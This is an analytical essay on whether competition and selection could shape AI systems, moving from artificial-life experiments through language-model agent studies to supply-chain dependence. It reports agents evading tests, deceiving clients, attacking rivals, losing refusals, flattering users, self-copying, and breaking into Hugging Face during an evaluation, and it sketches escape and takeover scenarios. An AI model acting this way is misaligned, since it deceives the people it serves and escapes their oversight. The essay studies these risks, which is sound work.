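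Programs in Tierra couldn't overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's code. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying, so they ran a neighbour's to reproduce. Because they were shorter, they took less time to copy. Hosts then evolved so that the parasites couldn't use their code, and *hyperparasites* evolved after that. When a parasite tried to run a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite captured the parasite's processor time and used it to copy itself.

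In Tierra, parasites couldn't reproduce without a host, yet they did nothing for their hosts. This clearly shows that depending on others doesn't lead to helping them. The dependence did give the hosts some protection as a group, because parasites couldn't multiply where hosts were scarce, which gave the hosts a chance to recover.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI companies. A program in Tierra could not earn processor time by being useful, because there was nobody for it to be useful to. The programs also never had to pay for the computer or deal with it wearing out. They competed for shares of a machine that Ray maintained, and none of them could have built another one.

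### Avida, where programs could earn their time

Avida, a later system, filled one of these gaps by rewarding programs for work. Its programs copy themselves and mutate, and they can get extra processor time by doing logical operations on numbers they receive. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how complicated abilities evolve. The hardest operation they rewarded compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they match. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when easier operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when they weren't.

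This is encouraging for anyone who hopes, as Tyler Cowen does, that AI will evolve to please the people who copy it. The programs could at first only copy themselves, and rewarding them with compute made many of them competent at their tasks. But the reward was for correct answers, which the software could check perfectly.

Ofria wanted to study evolution without any increase in copying speed, so whenever a program mutated, he had the system test the mutant by itself and delete it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs kept getting faster anyway because the test was imperfect. It used different input numbers from the ones programs normally received, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they were given the test's numbers.

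He changed the test so that its numbers looked like the ordinary ones. This worked until programs evolved that did the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. Such a program was sometimes slow during its test and fast afterwards. Because the system tested only new mutants, a strain that passed once by luck could spread through exact copies without being tested again.

The programs in Avida could not have intended to deceive Ofria. The story is good evidence that selection can produce evasion even in very simple programs. It also suggests that Boudry's requirement of many generations of successful deceivers is easier to meet than it sounds, at least where generations are short. A company that tests a model only before release relies on a single round of testing, much as Ofria did.

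On the other hand, the programs evolved to evade the test because Ofria was deleting fast copiers, which selection strongly favoured, and he never rewarded a program for being slow. He was also the only customer, and no rival designers were offering him programs that really did copy slowly. Such competition might have helped him if he could tell those programs from ones that only appeared slow during the test.

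### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, but in 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that such programs can also arise from random code. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of code, each 64 bytes long. They repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves again. As it ran, the code could rewrite itself and the string it was joined to. The researchers didn't reward strings for anything they did.

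Very little happened for a long time. Then, in about 40% of runs, a string that could copy itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its descendants took over the memory. Something similar happened with several other programming languages, including the instructions of a 1970s processor, but not with one extremely minimal language.

So copying and selection can start without a designer intending either. I don't think the experiment tells us much more than that about AI. It let every piece of code overwrite its neighbours, which operating systems are designed to prevent, and a string of 64 bytes is much more likely to arise by chance than a working language model. An AI that began to copy itself would almost certainly do so with abilities that people had given it.

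### Language models as the source of mutations

Most of these programs improved gradually through small, accidental errors. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to write and revise programs for Core War, the game that Farmer and Belin described. Each program, called a warrior, tries to be the last still running by making the others crash. In every round, the language model has to produce a warrior that does well against all the winners of earlier rounds, so the opposition keeps getting harder.

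Later warriors were good against opponents in general, not just the ones they had trained against. Separate runs of the experiment also ended up with warriors that behaved alike.

That similarity gives some support to the idea that competition can matter more than a designer's intentions, because different starting points led to much the same strategy. The experiment is also a case of breeder selection with an unfriendly result, since the researchers fully controlled which warriors got copied and chose to reward destroying rivals.

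But Core War has only one way to win. An AI company can win by being cheaper, more pleasant to use or more trustworthy than its competitors, and these don't all favor the same traits. A warrior that crashes every other program in memory wins the game, but a company that destroyed everyone else would be ruined because it would have no customers left.

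## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a Core War program, which does only what its code makes it do, an agent built on a language model also has habits learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of people starving, fighting and betraying one another. If such an agent attacks a rival in a simulated famine, it may be responding to the shortage or imitating those accounts, and few experiments separate these two causes.

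### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a simulated world similar to Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs search a grid for sugar. Their agents ran on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now more than a year old. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still. It gained 50 by reaching a food source and died when its energy ran out. The prompt gave it no goal but listed possible actions, including sharing energy, using 150 units to reproduce, and killing a neighbour to take its energy.

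In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

In another test, agents were instructed to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

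Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models something like a survival instinct, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results count against the claim about size, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always walked into the poison. Refusing the poison isn't much evidence of an instinct either, because an agent might refuse just to complete its task. A dead agent can't bring back treasure, and even the models that always complied got only about half as far as they did on the safe route.

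Both tests also seem to have used only about six trials per model, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from five in six to one in six. If there were six trials with the sentence and six without, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time.

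If the drop is real, it counts against the idea of an instinct. Masumori and Ikegami think it shows that GPT-4o had been fighting for its life rather than playing a game. But a starving animal doesn't calm down when someone calls its situation a game, whereas a writer who learns that the story is about a game will write a different next scene. One attacker's message to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack", could have come from a film script.

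Premise 3 requires only differences in copying, not an instinct. In a separate run with plenty of food, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being instructed to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But the prompt offered reproduction as an option at every step, and all the agents ran the same model with the same instructions, so there were almost no differences for selection to act on.

### The cost of helping

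A year later, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) tied agents' survival to how much computing they used. Agents lost energy for every *token* they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), and larger models lost more per token. They earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out of energy switched off until another agent donated some. Five small open models played for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated the game five times.

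Whether the agents donated energy to each other depended on one line of the prompt. Agents instructed to maximize their own energy made no donations in the main experiment. When the instruction was to maximize the group's total, the agent running Gemma 4 E4B spent 29% of its turns donating. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. The Gemma agent survived all 30 rounds under the first instruction, but only about 24 on average under the second. The group didn't benefit much, because the revived models spent over twice as much energy as they earned.

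This looks like premise 4 on a small scale, because giving energy to others shortened the giver's own life. However, the recipients were other AIs, and the givers were following instructions. The agents also showed very little malice when competing. In one version, an agent could spend ten units to make a job worthless to everyone, and only one agent did so, four times.

Being cheap to run mattered more. In the selfish version, the three smallest models always lasted 30 rounds, while the two larger ones lasted an average of 14 and 5 rounds. When the researchers charged every model the same price per token, none ran out.

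Selfish agents don't always do best. In the simulations of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents instructed to be selfish did badly against groups of moral agents because the selfish agents attacked each other. One decided that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous rival and struck first. But *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that societies of smaller models sharing a stock of fish often survived longer when they started out selfish. The altruistic societies sometimes caught too little and starved.

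### Ten generations of donors

Unlike those simulations, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) based new agents on the winners. Twelve agents running the same model played a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient got twice that amount. The agents all grew richer if they all gave, but each did better in the short run by keeping what it had. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

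Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of their five runs, while GPT-4o agents became slightly less cooperative in all five of theirs. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose began with average donations of 50% or more, and the other two began at 44% and 47%, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. In terms of Price's equation, the change may have come mostly from how the trait was passed on and only a little from who survived. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule this out. They had also told the agents that the best half would survive, so the agents could plan for that.

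Even if cooperation did evolve, it was among the agents themselves. Vallinder and Hughes point out that nobody would want agents from different firms to cooperate to fix prices.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) dealt with both problems. Its twenty agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and answered arithmetic questions. Each question was to calculate the product of two five-digit numbers minus the product of two others. The agents differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a model before any task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, Sonnet created a replacement by rewriting the system prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the rules, remember earlier rounds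 or learn how they had done.

One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes and charged one unit per token. As a control, the researchers also ran populations with no money at all, in which they replaced two agents at random each round with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. The averages over ten runs of 25 rounds were:

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
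|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

The payments explain the split. When tokens cost money, an agent that writes 309 of them loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt after five rounds. An agent that writes fewer than 100 makes a profit even if it is always wrong. When mistakes cost money, an agent must get four out of five answers right to break even.

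The surviving prompts changed to match. "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" appeared in one market and "You are a silent calculator" in the other. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

This is the best laboratory evidence for premises 1 and 3 with language models, and it also shows premise 4 operating under the condition that makes it dangerous. Agents benefited their customers by being accurate, but accuracy took tokens and nobody paid for it. It nearly disappeared, even though wrong answers never earned more than right ones. With fines in place, the same process produced good workers.

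In the control, accuracy rose even though nobody was selecting for it. The rise may be chance, but it suggests that Sonnet tends to write more careful instructions when it rewrites a prompt. If so, the charge for tokens overcame a bias towards good work in Sonnet, which did the copying.

The size of the collapse probably doesn't carry over to real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately picked a task on which Sonnet needs to write out its working, and an agent with a calculator could have given short, correct answers. Few customers would knowingly pay for answers that are wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some kinds of work nobody can check the answers, or nobody bothers to. They also wrote the rules of both markets, so in one sense this is careless breeder selection.

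Real users copy one another imperfectly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who switch to the models and attitudes of peers who are doing better, and who occasionally switch at random. In the simulation, no combination of model and attitude takes over permanently, and the mix fluctuates around an equilibrium.

### Bidders that learn to lie

Competition can change agents through selection among rivals, but agents can also rewrite their own strategies, as they did in the experiments in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had accurate information about its own abilities, while the client, played by GPT-4o, had only the bidders' claims.

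After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions. When the agents had no guidance for or against honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures also rose for the other five models.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't show this, because each agent revised its strategy only once. The models were already deceiving the client in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, so the deception did not emerge from the competition. The client never found out whether a winner could do the work, so an honest bidder could not build a reputation. When the researchers steered the revisions towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, although about 40%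 of its turns still contained something deceptive.

What the results do support is Harris's narrower claim that deception pays when evaluators reward the impression a system makes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further because its agents rewrite their own code. As Boudry pointed out, people choose the coding tests used to score the agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains that the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive are also fixed, and leaves changing them to future work.

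Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. This measure is close to Harris's lineage exponent and should favour agents whose descendants do well over agents that only score well now. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

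Boudry's point applies to these systems too, as long as people set the score. But a score protects only what it measures.

### What happens to refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how agents' safety changed as they improved themselves at other tasks. One agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its prompt. When the agent was told to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose to only 66.9%.

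Another of their experiments is closer to selection. Over 20 rounds, a search program tried different ways of organising an agent's work, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on programming tests. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The chosen arrangement wrote three answers and combined them, which looked harmless but tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the request was for something harmful.

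The score covered only ordinary programming, so nobody had selected directly against refusing. Refusing became less common, as accuracy had in the arithmetic market, because it was negatively correlated with something the score rewarded.

A simulated customer-service agent shows how ratings can do the same. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 it had connected refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour deteriorated sharply. This result qualifies Tyler Cowen's hope that AIs will evolve to please the people who copy them, because the agent was pleasing customers at its employer's expense.

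These are real measurements, but mostly of single agents changing themselves. In a June 2026 review, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues make the larger claim that competition can remove the safer variants from a whole population. Safety checks take effort, so agents that skip them perform better and leave more successors. They argue that a population could become unsafe this way even if every agent in it had passed a safety test, and that tests of individual agents wouldn't reveal the problem.

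The paper supports this with reasoning and citations but doesn't measure it. Its experiments instead test whether an attacker's changes persist in two popular agent programs. The claim about testing is also too strong, because someone who kept testing every agent would notice careless ones becoming more common. Tests would miss the change if they took place only before release, or if the harm arose only when many agents acted together.

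Researchers could test the main claim fairly easily by putting cautious and careless agents into a market like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, charging them for the time their checks take, and counting how many cautious ones remain after 25 rounds. The result would presumably depend on whether skipping checks ever harmed customers.

### Tests of self-copying

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or their software made the copies. Open selection would become much more likely if AI systems could copy themselves, so several groups have tested whether they can.

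The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success rates on its self-copying tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tasks are simplified, and the institute doubted that the models it tested would succeed in the real world. Newer models may well do better.

Doubt remains partly because copying takes several steps. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all of them only 13% of the time. An escaped copy would also have to survive people's attempts to remove it. If every copy tried to make one more each week and succeeded 60% of the time, the population would still shrink if people found and deleted more than 37.5% of the copies each week. At a success rate of 5%, deleting just under 5% a week would be enough. The rise in test scores therefore matters because a higher success rate makes the defenders'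 job harder, but the scores alone don't show whether a population of copies would grow.

Agents can copy instructions to one another without copying the model. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a self-spreading attack passed the attacker's instructions from one agent to another in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. Instructions are far smaller than a model's weights, so they are much easier to move. If the instructions changed as they spread, and some versions spread better than others, they would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection while the models underneath stayed the same.

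Success in a test of self-copying is evidence of an ability, but not that selection has already favoured systems that copy themselves. In the institute's tests, the models were asked to do it. Developers have trained models to operate computers well, and a model that can set up software for a customer can probably do much of the work of copying itself. As with an escape, selection would begin only if the copies persisted and left modified successors, and a test normally stops before that can happen.

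## Observation: what selection acts on in systems now in use

Outside tests, companies make modified successors to their AI models several times a year. A company trains a model on chips that it owns or rents, checks it, and runs copies for customers. Each request uses chips for a moment, so a model that gets twice as many requests needs roughly twice as many chips. The company pays for them with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue later. When a newer model does the work better or more cheaply, the company moves customers to it and reuses the chips.

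A model can therefore succeed by having many instances running today and by contributing weights, training data or a recipe to the next version. Generations are short. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. Four months is near the short end of Lo and Zhao's estimate. But developers could still pay to use GPT-5.1 in their own products, so a retired model may keep running for fewer customers.

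Safety rules sometimes override demand. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up some revenue, though it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The case shows that a developer will reject a model when it finds a dangerous trait, but not how many such traits it misses.

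### The return of GPT-4o

Customers can also keep a model in use. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o stayed available to subscribers until 13 February 2026.

The protest kept GPT-4o in use for about six more months. Hendrycks expected companies to keep AI systems that were hard to switch off because daily operations relied on them. GPT-4o was hard to switch off partly because people were fond of it. Fondness keeps a model in use just as well as operational reliance does, and GPT-4o didn't need to intend to inspire it.

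When OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how much people liked it, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

OpenAI's choice of default model mattered far more than the protest. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT's queries before its first withdrawal. Most of the people who sent those queries never joined the protest and simply used whichever model they were given.

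However, GPT-4o's manner outlasted the model. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, user feedback also led to changes in the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model themselves before the February deadline.

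### Does liking track benefit?

OpenAI said some people had wanted GPT-4o back because they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and others because they preferred its warmth. People who use a chatbot for work can usually tell whether it helps. It's harder to tell whether a warm conversation has done any good, because people can enjoy a conversation that leads them to a bad decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing.

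Some evidence suggests that flattery brings people back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas extravagantly, then withdrew it within days after users complained. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, people who tested the update returned to it more often, and OpenAI released it even though its safety team had flagged the flattery. That account is secondhand, from a forum post written with AI assistance, so the details may be wrong.

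The same trait therefore attracted testers and then provoked a backlash. The flattery was crude enough for people to notice and mock. Milder flattery might have increased return visits without annoying anyone, and Ely and Szentes's model suggests that such small deviations are the ones that last.

People return to products that help them as well as ones that harm them, so return visits alone can't show whether a product is harmful. To find out, a company would have to follow users for months and check whether their work, health or finances had improved. In explaining why it restored GPT-4o and later retired it, OpenAI cites what people said they liked and how many still used the model, but no data of this kind.

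### Agents that must pay for their own compute

GPT-4o's admirers could only ask a company to keep running it. A few projects have tried to take that decision away from companies by having agents earn the money for their own computing. Under the test in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent supports itself if its expected revenue over some period at least equals what it spends on running the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only just passes can keep running but can't copy itself, because it would also need to save the money to start the copy.

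In simulation, the program EternalSeedBox, which rents servers with Bitcoin, kept copying itself when it had income, and ran out of money and expired on schedule when it had none. But *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* reports that the simulated income was set high enough to guarantee a surplus, so the test can't show whether real customers would pay.

Spore.fun tested the idea in practice. Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued its own meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate) and was meant to pay its computing bills from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could launch offspring with slightly different settings, such as how often they posted on social media. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such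 as 14 days, was supposed to shut down.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the agents' posts and transactions and interviewed the developers. They counted five generations:

| Generation | Agents | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By May 2025 all 13 descendants had died out. Only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

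Traders who hoped a token would rise paid for all of this, so the agents did well while traders were excited about meme coins and badly afterwards. The developers also gave the agents a lot of help. Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, ruined early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to stop them. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's token could vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children.

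Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations online, Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its offspring, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Only their stored memories differed, so this variation arose without any change in code. Tong then drew up different rules for the two lines. But with 14 agents and prices that rose and fell with fashion, nobody could tell whether either attitude helped an agent survive.

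The Automaton project made bolder claims a year later. Its page, *Automaton*, advertises an AI that can earn its existence, replicate and evolve "without needing a human". Sigil Wen launched it in February 2026, and *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* (Nancy, 2026) reported over 18,000 registered agents within days. Registration doesn't show that an agent ran for long or earned anything. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum thread about one public registry of agents, found that ordinary cryptocurrency wallets dominated the activity and that agents seldom dealt with each other.

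Wen supplied at least some of the money himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which he described loading $1,000 of credit at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and reaching the limit on his own credit cards. He was vague about which activities made money. According to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, the agents bought their servers and access to language models through the project's own commercial service. The project could therefore collect fees from agents that never made a profit. Speculators also traded a token named after the project, and its total value briefly passed $11 million. The publicity figures do not show how many agents covered their own costs, which is the most important number.

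Smaller trials have mostly gone badly. *The Graveyard*, by build or die, lists 66 agents that stopped when their deposits ran out or their users shut them down, but it can't give a survival rate because it includes only agents that stopped. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) reported $0 in revenue after a person had provided a server and about $10. In the one more favorable account, six agents each received $600, and one was still running five months later. Enterprise DNA took that account from a single thread on X and warned readers to treat the details carefully.

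Chopra tried something similar in *Asking agents to make money to survive* (2026), telling two agents on a simulated internet to make money by any means necessary or die. The agent with only 10,000 tokens left looked for honest work and wrote that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens" than cheat. The other had a million tokens and invented a name, an address and a work history to get jobs. Neither earned anything, so the second agent gained nothing by lying. Both decided early on that they were in a simulation, and two runs are too few to show how scarcity affects honesty.

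These failures happened because an agent on its own has no customers, reputation or legal identity, and has to look for the same odd jobs as everyone else on the internet. A copy of the same model that works for a company gets all three from its owner. For now, then, AI systems that people own should outcompete those that operate on their own.

### Personas that users repost

Copying text takes far less computing power than running an agent. Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and found chatbot *personas*, or characters, that seemed to spread through their users. Typically, someone talked to ChatGPT at length until it adopted a mystical character preoccupied with spirals and its own consciousness. The user then posted the character's writings online. Some posts included "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, or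 "spores", which store enough information to recreate a particular one. When Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half worked.

This is closer to open selection than anything in the cryptocurrency projects. No company set out to breed these personas, and a seed becomes more common when more people repost it. Users did the work, and the compute came from whoever paid for their chatbots.

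It is much less clear that the personas have evolved. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. If so, the personas resembled one another mainly because they came from the same model, usually GPT-4o, and not through inheritance. She noticed that the craze cooled in August 2025 and suspects that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was the cause. If she is right, the personas depended heavily on one company's product. To show evolution, a researcher would have to find that late seeds spread better than early ones. Lopez was looking for such accounts, so we can't tell from her collection how common they were.

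Lopez considers most of these relationships parasitic because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs, though she found some that seemed harmless or even good for the user. A commenter objected that the users may have been acting out of misguided altruism, thinking they were helping a conscious being in trouble. Lopez answered that a host's good intentions don't stop something from being a parasite. She is right about selection, since a persona spreads equally well whether or not the user is helping it willingly. But the commenter's point matters for remedies, because users who help willingly can change their minds. Lopez reports that users most often broke free when a persona told too blatant a lie.

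*Persona Parasitology* asks what comparing personas to parasites would predict. The jellyfish experiment suggests that personas that spread widely should do more harm on average than personas that stay with one person. This is because a persona that has already spread to strangers loses less when a user stops using chatbots than a persona that depends on that user alone.

Contact between agents isn't enough for selection to occur. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents can vote and comment on one another's posts, but a researcher said in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that this doesn't change how they behave. Being popular there also doesn't give an agent any descendants.

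### Forty years of computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network. Boudry describes worms and viruses as a natural experiment running since the 1980s. They have had billions of computers to infect, and some are designed to keep changing their own code, yet they have not come close to taking over the internet. He expects escaped AI, like them, to face a permanent struggle with an industry that works to find and remove it.

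The record is better evidence against a sudden takeover than against a lasting nuisance. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers, and was still being found years later.

Worms also evolve poorly. A worm that scrambles its code usually changes how the code looks but not what it does, and most new abilities come from human programmers. Once computer owners fix the flaw that a worm exploits, it has no other way to spread. An agent that can write software could look for another flaw.

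A worm can be tiny and run on an ordinary office computer, while a leading language model needs a lot of expensive hardware. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that an escaped AI would have to steal a great deal of computing power without anyone noticing, especially if it wanted to train a better version of itself. An agent could instead copy only its instructions and run them through stolen accounts, but it would then depend on the company that served the model, which could close the accounts.

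Agents can also break into other people's systems without being told to spread. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined in. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to get a better score, and there was no sign that they wanted to survive or collect computing power for its own sake. This fits Heylighen's view that models take their goals from the tasks people set them. But a developer who copied the highest-scoring agents without checking how they got their scores would be breeding agents that break into computer systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

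### How much of this is breeding

Nearly all the selection among AI systems today is breeder selection. OpenAI, for example, decided which models ChatGPT's users could have, and Lopez puts those users at 190 million a day in 2025. Even on the very generous assumption that all 18,000 registered Automaton agents had been running at once and paying their own costs, there would have been about one such agent for every 10,000 of those users.

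As in dog breeding, the result of selection depends on what the people choosing look for. AI companies look mainly at revenue, running costs, test scores, users' reactions and breaches of safety rules.

People could come to play a smaller part in choosing the traits of AI systems without any AI escaping their control. Suppose a company let software test thousands of variants of an AI system on its users and keep the ones that people used most. The company would still own the systems and could still stop the process. But its managers would no longer be choosing any particular trait, and might not know which traits they were getting.

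Another of Boudry's readers suggested that selection really acts on a person together with an AI. This describes most of the cases above fairly well, including the traders who kept Spore.fun's agents running and the Reddit users who posted on behalf of their personas. Boudry replied that people have always used tools, and that societies have spent thousands of years weeding out fraudsters and predators. Courts and reputations can do this because there is a person to punish. They would be much less able to restrain an agent with nobody behind it, but so far such agents have rarely been able to pay for their own servers.

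## Engineering evidence: what hardware still needs from people

An agent that could pay for its own server would still need others to build the server, power it and replace its parts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how long people will have to do that work. But Lee, a technology journalist, didn't dispute Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now keep AI running.

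It is only a guess. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it needs over time. Nobody seems to have done this yet, though mining agencies, chipmakers and robot firms publish enough to show roughly where people work in it.

### From the mine to the data centre

AI chips start as silicon, one of the most common elements on Earth. The hard part is melting it without contaminating it, so manufacturers use crucibles of very pure quartz. In *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Goodin (2026) finds no economic substitute for most uses of such quartz. Two American companies operating around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and one company in China shipped about 85% of it in 2023, according to CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*.

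China announced large new quartz deposits in 2025. In early tests, their quartz was 99.995% to 99.998% pure, compared with more than 99.999% for Spruce Pine's, so it had at least two to five times as much impurity. Synthetic quartz could also work but usually costs too much. Losing Spruce Pine would therefore make chips more expensive but probably wouldn't end their production.

Production of the metals is concentrated too. USGS's *Gallium* (2026) reports that China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in power electronics. China also refined about 760 tonnes of indium in 2025, more than four times as much as South Korea, the next largest refiner. Data centres need indium for lasers, fibre coatings and some solder, according to USGS's *Indium* (2026). But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until the 2010s, so other countries could presumably resume production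 at a cost.

Factories slice the purified silicon into wafers, and lithography machines print circuits on them with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it buys the mirrors for them from one German company, Zeiss. ASML's engineers assemble each machine at the customer's factory and service it afterwards.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Google designs for itself. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make almost all the DRAM (working memory) used with them (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Packaging plants then join processor and memory into one unit, mostly by machine. At the data centre, technicians bolt the servers into racks and connect the power, cooling and network cables by hand.

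Each step has so few suppliers that a handful of firms or governments could refuse to supply an AI system that treated people badly, which gives people a good deal of leverage. But the same concentration would make the supply chain easier to capture. An AI system that controlled ASML, TSMC and the memory makers would have much less need to win over anybody else.

### Who mends the machines?

In a modern chip factory, or *fab*, machines do nearly all the processing and carry most of the wafers. People still move materials between floors and unpack supplies, according to Tom's Hardware. In older fabs, they also push wafer containers on carts.

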